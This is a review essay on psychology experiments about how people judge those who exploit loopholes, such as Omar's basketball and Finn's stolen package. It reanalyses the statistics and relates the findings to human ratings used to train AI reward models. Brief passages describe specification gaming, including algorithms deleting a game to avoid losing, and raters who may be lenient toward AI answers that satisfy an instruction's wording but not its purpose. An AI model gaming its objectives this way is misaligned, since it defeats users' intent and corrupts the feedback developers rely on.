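# How adults judge and punish people who exploit loopholes, and what this means for human ratings that train AI

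## What is a loophole, and what is measured when people judge one?

People exploit a loophole when they understand what a speaker or rule-maker wants but deliberately act on another possible reading of the words that suits them better. Lawyers, historians and collectors of folk tales have long written about loopholes, but psychologists began running experiments on them only in the last few years. They ask adults, and sometimes children, to judge a person who uses a loophole and compare them with one who obeys and one who refuses. AI systems also sometimes satisfy the wording of an instruction while defeating its point. Developers train these systems partly on human judgments, and the people judging may be more forgiving of such behaviour than the developers would like.

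In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave participants a short story about a man called Omar. He is bouncing a basketball in the kitchen when his housemate comes in and says, "Hey, no bouncing balls in the kitchen." Each participant read one of three endings, in which Omar takes the ball outside, starts bouncing it in the living room instead, or keeps bouncing it in the kitchen.

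Going outside is compliance, because Omar does what the housemate meant. Carrying on is non-compliance (also called refusal or defiance), because he openly fails to do what the housemate asked, under any reading of the words. Researchers often distinguish the letter of a rule, which is its literal wording, from its purpose or spirit, which is what the rule-maker wants it to achieve. Moving to the living room is loophole exploitation, because Omar follows the letter of the request but defeats its purpose.

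Parece and colleagues never state what the housemate wants, though, so readers have to infer it. Most will presumably infer peace and quiet. But if the housemate was worried about the glasses on the kitchen counter, bouncing the ball in the living room is plain compliance. People therefore can't identify a loophole from behaviour alone. They also have to guess what the speaker wanted and whether the actor knew it.

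*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), an AI paper that borrows from the psychology, lists four abilities Omar needs to exploit the loophole. He must represent his own goal (more bouncing), infer the housemate's goal, recognise that the two conflict, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous.

Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, sketched how such abilities might work together. They start from Rational Speech Acts models, mathematical models in which a listener works out what a speaker probably means by reasoning about how the speaker chooses words. A cooperative listener takes the meaning the speaker probably intended and plans an action that satisfies it. A listener whose goals differ from the speaker's also works out the intended meaning, but sees that acting on it would mean giving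 up something he wants. He then starts what Bridgers and colleagues call a "loophole search", in which he goes back over the possible meanings, weights them by how useful they are to him, and plans as if a useful one were what the speaker had in mind. They proposed this as a model still to be built and tested.

The account also requires that the person have some reason not to refuse outright. *Loopholes*, a fuller paper from the same line of research, opens with Cossack cavalry in Russia in 1917, whose officers ordered them to block a march of mill-workers. Open refusal would have been mutiny, so the Cossacks lined up their horses as a barrier and sat still while the marchers ducked underneath. Cases at home have the same structure but lower stakes. Parents told Bridgers and colleagues about a child who had to "do some reading" and read one sentence, and about another who had to stop jumping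 on "that couch" and moved to a different couch.

### Confusion, lies and harmless breaches

An honest misunderstanding can look exactly like a loophole to an observer. In one of Bridgers and colleagues' stories, a father tells his son to stop playing on the Xbox, and the boy picks up a PlayStation. A nine-year-old participant reasoned that the boy would be in no trouble if he was confused, and perhaps in a little if he was doing it on purpose. The same difficulty arose in the researchers' survey of parents, some of whom said their child first used a loophole at age two. Bridgers and colleagues thought it more likely that those children had not understood.

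This affects how to interpret the ratings, because the stories describe what the actor does but not what he was thinking. Bridgers and colleagues acknowledge that some children in their study may have thought the protagonist was confused when he was meant to be crafty. A mild rating from such a child would be a judgment of confusion rather than craftiness. This is less of a concern with adult characters, because it is hard to believe that they misunderstand. Omar, for example, is unlikely to think that his housemate objects specifically to kitchens, and Parece and colleagues remark that claims of real misunderstanding in their stories "don't pass the giggle test".

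Using a loophole is also distinct from lying. Omar, in the living room, has said nothing false. He may lie afterwards by claiming he thought only the kitchen was off limits, but a person could condemn that separately. In practice the two often occur together, and Bridgers and colleagues place feigned confusion in the same grey area between obeying and refusing. Pretence is optional, though, since the Cossacks' trick worked even when the marchers could see what they were doing.

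The reverse of a loophole is breaking a rule's wording while respecting its purpose. If the housemate's complaint is about noise and Omar bounces a silent foam ball on the kitchen floor, he has done what the words forbid, but the housemate has no reason to mind. In *Creative Non-compliance*, Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2023) use the title phrase to describe people who kept to the spirit but not the letter of the Covid-19 lockdown restrictions. Experiments on law often compare this kind of breach with loopholes, because it violates only a rule's wording and a loophole violates only its purpose.

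### Six ways to ask how bad it was

A person asked how bad it was that Omar moved to the living room could interpret the question in several ways.

| Measure | The question, put to Omar's case | What the answer expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted trouble | How much trouble will Omar get into with his housemate? | A forecast of the housemate's reaction |
| Speaker's upset | How upset is the housemate? | A guess about the housemate's feelings |
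| Permissibility | Is it permissible for Omar to bounce the ball there? | The participant's view of what the norms allow |
| Wrongness | Was it morally wrong? | The participant's verdict on a deliberate act |
| Blame | How much blame does Omar deserve? | How far he is at fault, given his intentions and reasons |
| Deserved punishment | What penalty ought he to receive? | The penalty the participant thinks fitting |

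Predicted trouble and predicted upset are judgments about someone else's state of mind. On the other measures, participants give their own opinions, which psychologists have often treated as interchangeable, even averaging them into one score.

In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, Malle (2021) sorts moral judgments into four classes: evaluations of good and bad, norm judgments (permissible, forbidden, obligatory), wrongness judgments and blame judgments. He treats punishment separately, as a response based on moral judgments. The classes differ in how much information a person has to consider. A norm judgment is about a type of action, usually one that nobody has performed yet. A wrongness judgment is about an intentional violation, so the person judging has to consider what the actor knew and wanted. Blame requires the most information: what happened, whether the actor caused it,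 whether he meant to, what his reasons were, and, if he did not mean to, whether he could and should have prevented it. Malle estimates that people need about 800 milliseconds for a wrongness judgment and twice that for blame.

People may judge the same act differently depending on which question they are asked. Malle's evidence includes a 2015 experiment on the trolley dilemma, in which a train will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. Of the participants asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes. If "morally wrong" were just the opposite of "permissible", about 35% of a separate group should have called the switch morally wrong, but 49% did. The 14-point gap is real but not enormous, and the groups also differed in timing, since one judged a choice still to come and the other judged a choice already made.

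Malle acknowledges contrary evidence. A 2010 study found very similar ratings whether people rated violations as wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and a 2017 study found no average difference among five such terms. He replies that these studies asked about finished acts and used rating scales throughout, which may have led participants to treat the questions as the same. This explanation is plausible but a conjecture, and he says a comprehensive comparison is still missing, so the case for separating permissibility from wrongness is suggestive at best.

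The evidence is firmer for separating wrongness from blame and punishment. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter, reviews work going back to experiments that Cushman published in 2008. People judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the actor wanted and believed, but when they decide how much to blame and punish, they also consider the outcome. They therefore find a failed attempt to hurt someone about as wrong as a successful one. They do not call accidental harm wrong, but they still think the person who caused it deserves some blame and punishment. This may be partly because they infer that the person was careless, but the chapter reports that bad outcomes also increase punishment directly.

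Suppose Omar's ball knocks over a lamp in the living room. If Kupfer and colleagues are right, people should blame him more but judge his action hardly more wrong, because his intentions are the same. A judgment based on intentions should also differ little between an Omar who moves to the living room and one who carries on in the kitchen, since both know what the housemate wants and choose to ignore it. The housemate may still find it harder to start an argument with the Omar who left the kitchen.

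People can also disapprove of a person without disapproving of the act. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study in which participants thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, although they called neither request wrong. Someone might likewise think that bouncing a ball in the living room is a minor offense but that a person who answers a housemate that way is sneaky. None of the six measures in the table is designed to record this opinion of the person, but it could affect the answers.

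Closeness to the wrongdoer is a further complication, and the two reviews cite findings that seem to conflict. Malle cites a 2012 study in which people judged a theft of clothes worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. The thief's identity affected how *bad* they found the theft but not how *wrong* they found it. Kupfer and colleagues cite later studies in which people judged the same misdeed less wrong when a friend or relative had committed it. Whichever finding holds, loophole stories are nearly all about people who know each other, while the participants judging Omar are strangers to him. To predict how Omar's housemate will react, they have to allow for whatever patience housemates have with one another, but they don't have to do this when judging what Omar deserves.

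The best-known loophole experiments asked participants to predict how someone would react to a loophole. Bridgers and colleagues asked adults how much trouble a child would get into with a parent, on a four-point scale from no trouble to a lot of trouble, how upset the parent would be, and how funny the parent would find it. Parece and colleagues asked the same three questions about adult characters, on a scale from 0 to 10. These questions are useful for learning why people use loopholes, because someone choosing between a loophole and a refusal cares about the reaction he will get. But the answers alone don't show what participants think he deserves. A participant could think Omar deserves as much reproach for the living room as for the kitchen, but honestly give a low trouble rating because they expect the housemate to sigh and let it go.

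"Trouble" is also a vague word. Between a parent and a child it suggests punishment, but between housemates, who cannot formally punish each other, it may mean only a quarrel.

At least one experiment has measured whether people blame the loophole user. In an expanded version of the 2023 study, also titled *Skirting the Sacred*, 453 participants judged blame, permissibility and offence. But the familiar claim that loopholes earn milder treatment comes mostly from questions about getting into trouble.

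### Specification gaming, raters and reward models

In AI, the closest counterpart to a loophole is specification gaming, also called reward hacking or gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective or test while defeating what its designers wanted. Bridgers and colleagues give the example of algorithms that learned to delete a game to avoid the negative score for losing it. Unlike loophole exploitation, specification gaming does not by definition require the system to understand what anyone wanted. *Loopholes* compares this to a bridge, which can fall down without being lazy.

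Developers pay human raters to score or compare AI outputs. They then train a reward model to predict the raters' preferences, and use its scores to train the AI system. A rater looking at an answer that fits the wording of an instruction but misses its purpose is in much the same position as a participant reading about Omar. The rater might be estimating how annoyed the user will be, deciding whether the answer broke the instruction, or judging how serious the failure is, but the developer receives the same kind of score in every case. If raters react as mildly to such answers as participants usually expect a housemate or a parent to react to a harmless loophole, the reward model will learn to predict that mildness.

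## Do adults rate loophole use between obeying and refusing?

Adults rate loophole use between obeying and refusing when asked how much trouble it will cause, but much closer to refusing. In an early test, Bridgers and colleagues recruited 55 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants read nine short stories in which a parent asks something of a child, based on incidents that parents had described in a survey. Each story had three possible endings. In one story, a mother tells her daughter Avni that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor, and Avni either obeys, ignores her or piles everything on top of her bed. In the loophole ending of another, a child told to put down the tablet puts it down but keeps looking at it.

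Each participant read every story once. Three stories ended in compliance, three in a loophole and three in non-compliance, so nobody was asked to compare two versions of the same story. After each story, participants rated trouble, upset and amusement by choosing one of four answers from a drop-down menu for each, and Bridgers and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 3.

Participants expected a child who used a loophole to get into 0.65 points less trouble than a child who refused, and they expected the parent to be 0.68 points less upset. This difference, the rating of non-compliance minus the rating of loophole exploitation, is the leniency gap. A gap of 0.65 is a little over a fifth of the scale. It would result if about two in three ratings dropped by one step, say from "trouble" to "a little bit of trouble", and the rest stayed the same. The standard error is 0.09, so the true average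 for people and stories like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8, which is well above zero.

Participants expected parents to find loopholes funnier than both refusal (by 0.77 points) and obedience (by 0.65 points), so loopholes did not fall between the two on amusement. Participants apparently thought a parent could be cross and amused at once.

How much trouble participants expected also depended on what the child was told. In one story, a child told not to go outside alone goes out with the dog. In another, a child told not to eat all of the popcorn openly finishes it. Participants expected the first child to get into more trouble, although that child used a loophole and the second disobeyed. Bridgers and colleagues attribute this to the greater harm that can come to a child outdoors without an adult. The leniency gap therefore holds between a loophole and a refusal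 of the same request, but not always across different requests.

For trouble and upset, Bridgers and colleagues report how far loophole use is from refusing, but not how far it is from obeying. Parece and colleagues report both distances. They used adult characters in harmless situations and also found that loophole use ranked between obeying and refusing. Their figures put it about four-fifths of the way towards refusing, so participants expected loopholes to be received badly, though not quite as badly as refusal.

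Neither experiment checked these forecasts against what real parents or housemates do. The survey behind the children's stories offers a little support. Its 260 parents reported loophole use, past or present, in 60% of their 425 children. After reading a definition with examples, 93% of the parents correctly identified a loophole in a test story and 91% non-compliance, so parents can tell the two apart. Some parents volunteered that a loophole had made them laugh, or that they couldn't really punish it because "people do it all the time". But the survey didn't ask parents how they had responded, and those who laughed may have been more willing to mention it than those who lost their temper.

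### Requests from bosses, landlords and mothers

*Loopholes* (*Cognition*, 2025) extended the question beyond parents and young children. Its first study found that loopholes are widespread and that people use them most often with equals or with those who have more power than they do. In the second study, people reliably distinguished loophole behaviour from both compliance and non-compliance. In the third, people thought others were most likely to use loopholes when the two sides' goals conflict and refusing would have bad consequences.

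These expectations make sense if a loophole brings less trouble than refusal. Suppose getting his own way is worth *g* to Omar, the man with the basketball, and he would face trouble of *R* for refusing and a smaller amount, *L*, for using a loophole. Obeying leaves him with zero, refusing leaves him with *g* − *R*, and the loophole leaves him with *g* − *L*, provided it gets him everything he wanted. If *g* is larger than *R*, he would have refused anyway, and the loophole only saves him some trouble. If *g* is between *L* and *R*, he would have obeyed if refusal were the only alternative, and the loophole tempts him away from obeying.

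When Omar and his housemate want the same thing, he has nothing to gain from disobeying. When refusing would get him into almost no trouble, a loophole can spare him very little. The calculation also suggests that a larger leniency gap would tempt more people to use loopholes. If *L* is about four-fifths of *R*, as in Parece and colleagues' harmless stories, only a person whose *g* falls in the narrow band between them will switch from obeying to using a loophole.

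*Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) shows the adult ratings in more detail, using them as a human baseline for testing language models. The ratings come from a 2023 preprint with the same title as the *Cognition* paper. They are probably those of its second study, although Murthy and colleagues don't say which study produced them.

The raters were 180 US adults, again from Prolific, who used the same four-point scales for trouble, upset and amusement. In the stories analysed, the person making the request, such as a boss, landlord or mother, always had more power than the person receiving it. According to the paper's main text, each participant read 12 stories. But according to an appendix, participants read 36, covering superiors, equals and subordinates, and Murthy and colleagues kept only the 12 with a more powerful speaker.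 Either way, the analysis uses four endings of each kind per person, or about 720 ratings of each behaviour, compared with 165 in the experiment on children.

Murthy and colleagues describe the human results without giving averages. Participants expected almost no trouble for compliance and moderate trouble for both loopholes and non-compliance, with less for loopholes. Ratings of upset followed the same order. Participants rated all three behaviours low for amusement but saw some humour in the loopholes. The order of the three behaviours is therefore the same in the larger sample as in the smaller one, and the description also fits the impression that people rate loopholes closer to refusal than to obedience.

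Murthy and colleagues kept only requests from people in a higher position, which leaves open whether the leniency gap also holds for requests from people in a lower one. A boss who exploits a loophole in an employee's request has little to fear from the employee, and readers might think it petty when he could have said no.

A separate task suggests that adults understand loopholes well enough to invent them. Murthy and colleagues gave 52 more participants a definition and three examples, then asked them to think of loopholes for 12 requests each. Two annotators sorted the answers and counted 77.4% as loopholes. In one request, a boss tells an employee making iced tea for an office party not to use too much sugar. A participant suggested using a little sugar and adding a substitute such as Splenda, which the annotators counted as a loophole. The tea would still be too sweet for a boss who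 dislikes very sweet tea, but the substitute could be what he wanted if he was worried about sugar, so the boundary between loophole and compliance is uncertain even in an example that researchers selected for print.

### Many loopholes are partial obedience

The adult stories, like the children's, came from real anecdotes. This makes them believable but less controlled as experimental material, because the loophole often gives the speaker part of what they wanted. The table lists cases from Bridgers and colleagues and from Murthy and colleagues, with what the speaker arguably still gets in each.

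| Request | Loophole | What the speaker still gets |
|---|---|---|
| A mother doesn't want to see anything on the floor | Avni piles everything on her bed | A clear floor |
| A child must not go outside alone | The child takes the dog | Some company for the child |
| A boss asks Yvette to add some paper to the copier | Yvette adds two sheets | Two sheets of paper |
| A mother tells Priyanka it is time to go to bed | Priyanka gets into bed and goes on watching TV | A daughter in bed |
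| An uncle tells his house-sitter Rika to hold no house parties | Rika holds a party in the backyard | Less mess indoors, probably |
| A father asks Jimmy whether he can change the radio station | Jimmy says that he can, and leaves it alone | Nothing |

Participants who ignored wording and judged only how far the speaker got what they wanted would still rate most of these loopholes between obeying and refusing, because most of them leave the speaker slightly better off than open refusal would. The leniency gap might then be largely a reward for partial obedience, and people might give the same reward to someone who broke the wording of a request but met half its purpose.

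Jimmy's case separates the two possibilities better than the others. The song keeps playing, just as it would have if he had refused, and he has added only a literal answer to his father's question. If participants expected less trouble for Jimmy too, his respect for the words, or the joke, must have counted for something. Murthy and colleagues report only the pattern across all their stories, which can't separate the two possibilities. A cleaner experiment would match every loophole with an open refusal that leaves the speaker equally well off. For instance, Yvette's loophole could be compared with the open refusal of a colleague who adds two sheets and says she won't add any more.

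Part of the measured gap could also come from raters who gave the character the benefit of the doubt, because the stories don't state motives. Murthy and colleagues told raters what the boss asked and what Yvette did, but told only the people inventing loopholes that she was busy and didn't want to fill the copier. Some raters may have assumed that only two sheets were left. We can't tell from these experiments how much of the gap comes from such raters.

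These stories may also make refusal look worse than it has to, because the defiant characters mostly just ignore the request. Omar keeps bouncing his ball, and the child who must not go out alone goes out alone. In another story, a mother upset with her son tells her daughter Kailani not to call him, and Kailani calls him (in the loophole version she texts him). None of them explains, apologises or asks whether the request could wait. An employee who doesn't want to fill the copier can say that she is busy and offer to do it after lunch. A boss might well mind that less than finding two sheets in the tray. The experiments show that adults expect loopholes to bring less trouble than flat disregard, but they don't compare loopholes with polite refusal.

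### The people and the stories behind the ratings

The participants in both sets of ratings lived in the United States and signed up for online studies. Most were White (64% in the experiment on children and 70% in the adult ratings). Murthy and colleagues note that culture affects how people respond to humour and to conflict with others, and they call for work with more diverse groups. People who feel bound by the spirit of a parent's or employer's instructions might find a loophole more insolent than a sulky refusal. Loopholes might also be treated more leniently than Americans expect in groups that see rules as a contest of wits.

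Children rank these behaviors in the same order as adults. *Learning Loopholes*, a set of four studies with 733 participants in the United States, most of them White, found that children aged four to ten expect less trouble for loopholes than for non-compliance. Bridgers and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in a pilot with 20 children, all of them White. Some lived in the United Kingdom, but the sample was far too small to compare countries.

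The adult studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Bridgers and Ullman co-authored the original study, the preprint that supplied the larger set of ratings, and the papers by Murthy and colleagues and Parece and colleagues. The studies also share stories. For example, Omar's housemate forbids bouncing balls in the kitchen in exactly the same words as Jared's landlord in Murthy and colleagues' set. Such overlap is normal in a young field, and the result has now held with new participants, with adult characters and on a different scale. But independent researchers have not yet tested it with their own stories and their own idea of what a typical loophole looks like.

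New stories would matter because the researchers collected the existing ones by asking people to recall loopholes, and people are more likely to remember and share the entertaining ones. A family may retell the story of a child who got around a bedtime rule with a clever quibble, but a tenant who used the wording of a lease to cheat a flatmate probably won't become an anecdote, or the flatmate will remember it as dishonesty rather than as a loophole. A collection made this way will lean towards harmless and charming stories, and ratings of it will tend to overstate how gently people expect others to treat loopholes in general.

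The stakes in the stories are correspondingly low. They involve copier paper, television and the choice of radio station, and in the most worrying one a child is outside with only a dog. Each story is a few lines long, so participants don't learn whether Yvette has done this before. A boss might smile at the first two-sheet refill and issue a warning after the fifth, but participants who read about a single incident can only give the first reaction.

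Research on third-party punishment, in which an onlooker can penalise someone for breaking a norm, gives the general idea some support, though it doesn't deal with loopholes. *Proof Under Reasonable Doubt* reports experiments, with payoffs in euros, in which onlookers punished less when it was ambiguous whether the person had broken the norm. In one experiment they could pay to find out. Those who paid reported more worry about making an unfair decision than those who preferred not to know, and they went on to punish more. Ambiguity seems to have held them back because they feared punishing someone who didn't deserve it, and the information relieved that fear.

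Loophole stories contain less of that kind of doubt. Readers know that Priyanka is in bed with the television on, and few will believe she misunderstood her mother. If doubt about guilt fully explained the leniency, the gap should be widest in stories where a real misunderstanding is plausible and nearly vanish in Priyanka's. Researchers could test this by comparing ratings story by story and asking separately whether the character understood the request.

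## Does the leniency hold when the act is morally wrong?

When the act is morally wrong, the leniency gap probably shrinks to less than half its usual size, and it may vanish. The evidence comes from Parece and colleagues, who wrote the story about Omar and his basketball as a harmless case to compare with a morally wrong one. They started with a man who discovers that his wife is having an affair and tells her, "I want you to stop seeing Bill." She leaves Bill and starts an affair with Ted. Parece and colleagues thought this would seem even more outrageous than a flat refusal, because the wife is unfaithful either way and, by quibbling, also treats fidelity as a joke. They predicted that people would expect a morally wrong loophole to cause as much trouble as refusing, or perhaps more, and that nobody would expect the person who made the request to find it funny.

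### The stolen package

In the first experiment, 360 adults in the United States each read twelve short stories. Half read only neutral stories like Omar's, and half read only moral ones. One of the moral stories is about Finn, who is out walking with friends when he notices a lot of packages on a neighbour's porch. No one is home, so he takes one. A friend tells him, "Put that package back." In the compliance ending, Finn puts it back. In the non-compliance ending, he takes it home. In the loophole ending, he puts it back but takes a different package home.

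Each participant read four stories with each kind of ending, never the same story twice, and rated trouble, upset and amusement from 0 to 10. The speaker was the character's superior in half of the stories and their equal in the rest.

Parece and colleagues took the neutral stories from real anecdotes. They wrote the moral stories to fit Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people have several distinct kinds of moral concern. The moral stories therefore covered harm, cheating, betrayal, subversion and degradation.

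The table shows the differences between ratings in scale points. The percentages were calculated from the differences that Parece and colleagues report and do not appear in their paper.

| | Neutral stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| **Trouble:** loophole minus compliance | 4.30 | 5.06 |
| **Trouble:** non-compliance minus loophole (the leniency gap) | 1.14 | 0.25 |
| **Trouble:** the loophole's position on the way from compliance to non-compliance | 79% | 95% |
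| **Upset:** loophole minus compliance | 4.76 | 5.03 |
| **Upset:** non-compliance minus loophole (the leniency gap) | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| **Upset:** the loophole's position on the way from compliance to non-compliance | 79% | 94% |

The loophole's position between compliance and non-compliance is its distance from compliance divided by the total distance between the two. For trouble, this is 4.30 ÷ (4.30 + 1.14), or 79%, in the neutral stories and 5.06 ÷ (5.06 + 0.25), or 95%, in the moral stories. Omar therefore avoids about a fifth of the extra trouble that refusing would have brought him, and a character like Finn avoids about a twentieth.

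Participants expected more trouble in the moral stories than in the neutral ones whether the character refused, complied or used a loophole, but the rating for loopholes rose most and came almost level with refusal. Parece and colleagues report a rise of 2.01 points for loopholes. From the same figures, the rise works out to about 1.1 points for refusal and about 1.25 for compliance. Compliance may have risen because Finn has already stolen something when his friend speaks up, and putting it back doesn't undo the theft. Participants expected refusal to bring about 5.4 points more trouble than compliance in the neutral stories and 5.3 in the moral ones, so that gap barely changed.

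Participants expected speakers to find neutral loopholes a little funny, rating them about 1.1 points higher than either obeying or refusing. In the moral stories, they expected loopholes to be no funnier than obeying or refusing. The humour and the leniency therefore occurred together, but the neutral and moral stories differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that one caused the other.

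The moral gap of 0.25 is not statistically significant (p = .181). If people expected the same trouble for both acts, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 18% of the time. The result is too imprecise to support Parece and colleagues' conclusion that loopholes in moral stories are as bad as non-compliance. With a standard error of 0.18, the true gap could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.6 points, a little over half of the neutral gap. There is much better evidence that the gap is smaller in the moral stories than in the neutral ones. The difference is 0.89 points, with a standard error of 0.26 (p = .002).

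### Choosing the worse of two acts

Parece and colleagues ran a second experiment because people who read only one ending might miss a difference that would be obvious if they saw both. In it, 150 new participants read the same stories with the loophole and the refusal side by side. As before, each person read either neutral or moral stories. For each story, they chose which act would get the character into more trouble with the speaker.

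Participants named the loophole as worse than refusal about twice as often when the act was immoral (about 32% of choices, compared with 15% for the neutral stories), but they still named refusal as worse about two times in three. These percentages come from converting the log-odds that Parece and colleagues report, which are −0.748 for the moral stories and −1.700 for the neutral ones.

The reported standard errors are probably too small. They match what 900 independent choices in each condition would produce (75 people making twelve choices each), but one person's twelve choices are related, and so are 75 people's choices about Finn. Both findings would remain statistically significant even if the true errors were three times as large.

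When asked to choose which act was worse, people still went easier on the immoral loophole, even though the separate ratings showed no reliable gap. This is partly because a choice records which act is worse but not by how much. If everyone thought that refusing would get Finn into very slightly more trouble, they would all choose refusal, but the average ratings would hardly differ.

Comparing the acts directly also makes a small difference easier to detect. In the first experiment, one participant's rating of Finn's loophole had to be compared with another participant's rating of his refusal, and people use a ten-point scale differently. Someone who reads only the loophole ending sees a thief going home with a package and might give it an eight, but they might have given the refusal an eight too. Someone who reads both endings can see that, in the loophole ending, Finn at least put back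 the package he was told to put back.

The choice may also exaggerate how many people see a difference, because participants had to pick one act even if they thought the two were equally bad. Suppose that 36% of the choices came from people who thought refusal was worse and 64% from people who saw no difference and guessed. If the guesses split evenly, the result would be 68% for refusal and 32% for the loophole, just as in the moral stories. So we can't conclude that a third of participants, or even any of them, thought the immoral loophole was worse.

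The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. The tendency to name refusal as worse was 44% as strong in the moral stories as in the neutral ones, measured by the logistic coefficients. If the gap in ratings shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 1.14 points to about 0.5. This estimate is rough because choices and ratings may not shrink in step, but 0.5 is within the range that the first experiment allows. Both results would then come from a weaker leniency gap, which an experiment with 180 people rating separate endings could easily fail to detect. The difference between rating endings separately and choosing between them also matters for AI, because developers often ask human raters to choose between two outputs.

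### The reversal that did not appear

Parece and colleagues were surprised that participants didn't judge immoral loopholes to be worse than refusals. They suggest that non-compliance may set a ceiling on how bad an act can seem, or that they hadn't explored enough cases.

One kind of ceiling is the top of the scale, since a participant who would give Finn's refusal a 10 can't rate the loophole any higher. The reported differences imply that refusals in the moral stories averaged at least 6.6, because the average for neutral compliance can't be below zero. That average could well include many 9s and 10s. The limit might even have caused some of the shrinkage, by holding down the ratings of refusals more than those of loopholes.

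But the second experiment had no such limit. A participant who thought both versions of Finn deserved the maximum could still say which was in more trouble, and most chose the one who refused. Participants also chose the loophole user more often in moral stories than in neutral ones. So the top of the scale can't fully explain the missing reversal or the shrinking gap.

Parece and colleagues may have meant that people's judgment reaches a ceiling, not that their ratings reach the top of the scale. Someone who openly refuses a moral demand has already ignored the speaker and done the wrong thing, so a loophole user may have no way to do worse on either count. Finn goes home with one stolen package in both endings. The loophole could be worse only if it added something, such as the insult of pretending to obey, and that insult would have to outweigh any credit he gets for returning the first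 package.

Asking people how much trouble an act would bring may be a poor way to learn whether they find it insulting. A friend could think Finn a worse person for swapping the packages without being any more likely to quarrel with him. In the story of the wife who has moved on to Ted, either ending might finish the marriage, so she could hardly get into much more trouble. People might agree that her answer was more contemptuous than a refusal but choose at random when asked which would bring more trouble.

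The leniency may also have reversed in individual stories. Parece and colleagues tested only the average across all the moral stories. An average of 32% naming the loophole as worse could come from a few stories in which most people did and many in which hardly anyone did. Some quibbles are surely more insulting than others. The affair with Ted mocks the husband who asked, but Finn's friend has lost nothing and may just be exasperated.

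### Blame, permissibility and offence

Both experiments measured predictions of the speaker's reaction, which can differ from judgments of blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) argue in *A Theory of Blame* that blame requires warrant, meaning that the person blaming needs grounds for it. Finn's friend could steal packages himself and so not care, or he could be furious for bad reasons.

The most direct evidence on how people morally judge loopholes is the third experiment in the later preprint, in which 453 participants rated blame, permissibility and offence. Parece and colleagues report in the abstract that moral context again had a "differential effect", but they give no averages or effect sizes there.

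A differential effect means moral context changed the ratings of loopholes and refusals by different amounts. Most likely, participants judged harmless loopholes more mildly than harmless refusals, and immoral loopholes about as harshly as immoral refusals, which is the pattern Parece and colleagues found for trouble. But the effect would also be differential if participants blamed Omar equally for the living room and the kitchen, and blamed Finn more for swapping the packages than for keeping the first one. That would be the reversal the researchers had looked for, and it would mean people showed no leniency towards harmless loopholes when they gave their own opinions. The abstract is compatible with both patterns.

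The three measures may well behave differently. Omar's housemate forbade bouncing balls only in the kitchen, so participants might say he may bounce one in the living room simply because nobody has told him not to. Finn's theft is impermissible even if nobody has forbidden it. A large difference in permissibility between the neutral and moral stories would therefore be unsurprising, and it would be little evidence of whether people excuse loophole users. An insulting loophole is more likely to be rated worse than a refusal on offence than on the other two measures.

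Blame is the most informative of the three. If participants still blamed the harmless loophole less than the harmless refusal, their leniency would be more than a prediction that other people will let it go. An experiment could test this by reporting blame separately for neutral and moral stories, with the size of each gap.

### What else differs between Omar and Finn

Parece and colleagues classified the stories as moral or neutral themselves, and they acknowledge that participants may have classified them differently. The two sets of stories also differ in several other ways, any of which could have narrowed the gap.

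One difference between the cases is whether the act was wrong before anyone objected. Omar may bounce a ball in his own home until his housemate asks him to stop. His reason to stop comes from the request, so a gap in its wording leaves some room to argue about what he has to do. Finn already has a reason not to steal, whatever his friend says, so he can do exactly what "Put that package back" says and still be a thief. Parece and colleagues similarly suggest that the speaker's exact request matters less once the behaviour itself is the problem.

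Alter, Kernochan and Darley studied a parallel case in *Morality Influences How People Apply the Ignorance of the Law Defense*. In four studies, laypeople judged criminal defendants who said they hadn't known they were breaking the law. Participants were more lenient when the defendant's conduct was moral or neutral, but they sentenced immoral defendants as though those defendants had known the law, even though all the defendants had broken identical laws. Alter and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary people want punishment to match what the offender deserves.

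These studies address two limitations of the loophole experiments. Every defendant faced the same law, whereas Omar and Finn received quite different requests, and participants chose a sentence themselves instead of predicting somebody's reaction. The results suggest that people stop giving credit for an excuse when they disapprove of what the person was doing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Finn, unlike a defendant who doesn't know the rule, knows exactly what his friend means, so he has no comparable excuse to lose. Parece and colleagues also doubt that plausible deniability explains the difference between neutral and moral stories.

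The stories also differ in whether the loophole helps the speaker. Omar's gives his housemate a quiet kitchen, or at least one where nothing gets broken, while Finn's gives the neighbour nothing, because one package is missing either way. If people are more lenient about loopholes partly because they often partly fulfil the request, the gap would shrink in Finn's story even if people didn't care about morality. The other moral stories may differ from Finn's in this respect, but the published analysis doesn't separate stories where the loophole helps someone from those where it doesn't.

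Finn's friend is also a bystander. Omar's housemate is the one annoyed by the bouncing, so it makes sense to ask how much trouble Omar will get into with him. The neighbour and the police have more reason to object to Finn's theft than the friend does, but participants predicted only the friend's reaction. They may have expected a companion on a walk to give up after one attempt, however serious they thought the theft was.

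A fairer comparison would keep the words and the loophole the same and change only what is at stake. Suppose Finn's wife has put his birthday presents on the table and wants him to wait until the evening. He picks one up, and she says, "Put that package back." He puts it back and opens another. The loophole is the same as on the porch, and it gives the speaker just as little of what she wanted, but nobody has stolen anything. If participants expected the loophole to bring clearly less trouble than open disobedience in the birthday version, but no less in the theft, partial obedience couldn't explain the difference.

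That comparison still wouldn't separate morality from harm, because theft hurts a neighbour and opening a present early hurts nobody. Parece and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be that moral loopholes involve more harm, but they say this remains to be examined. Psychologists dispute whether harm and immorality can be separated at all. Gray and colleagues propose a theory that ties moral condemnation almost exactly to one person harming another. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) think this theory oversimplifies the part that consequences play in moral evaluation.

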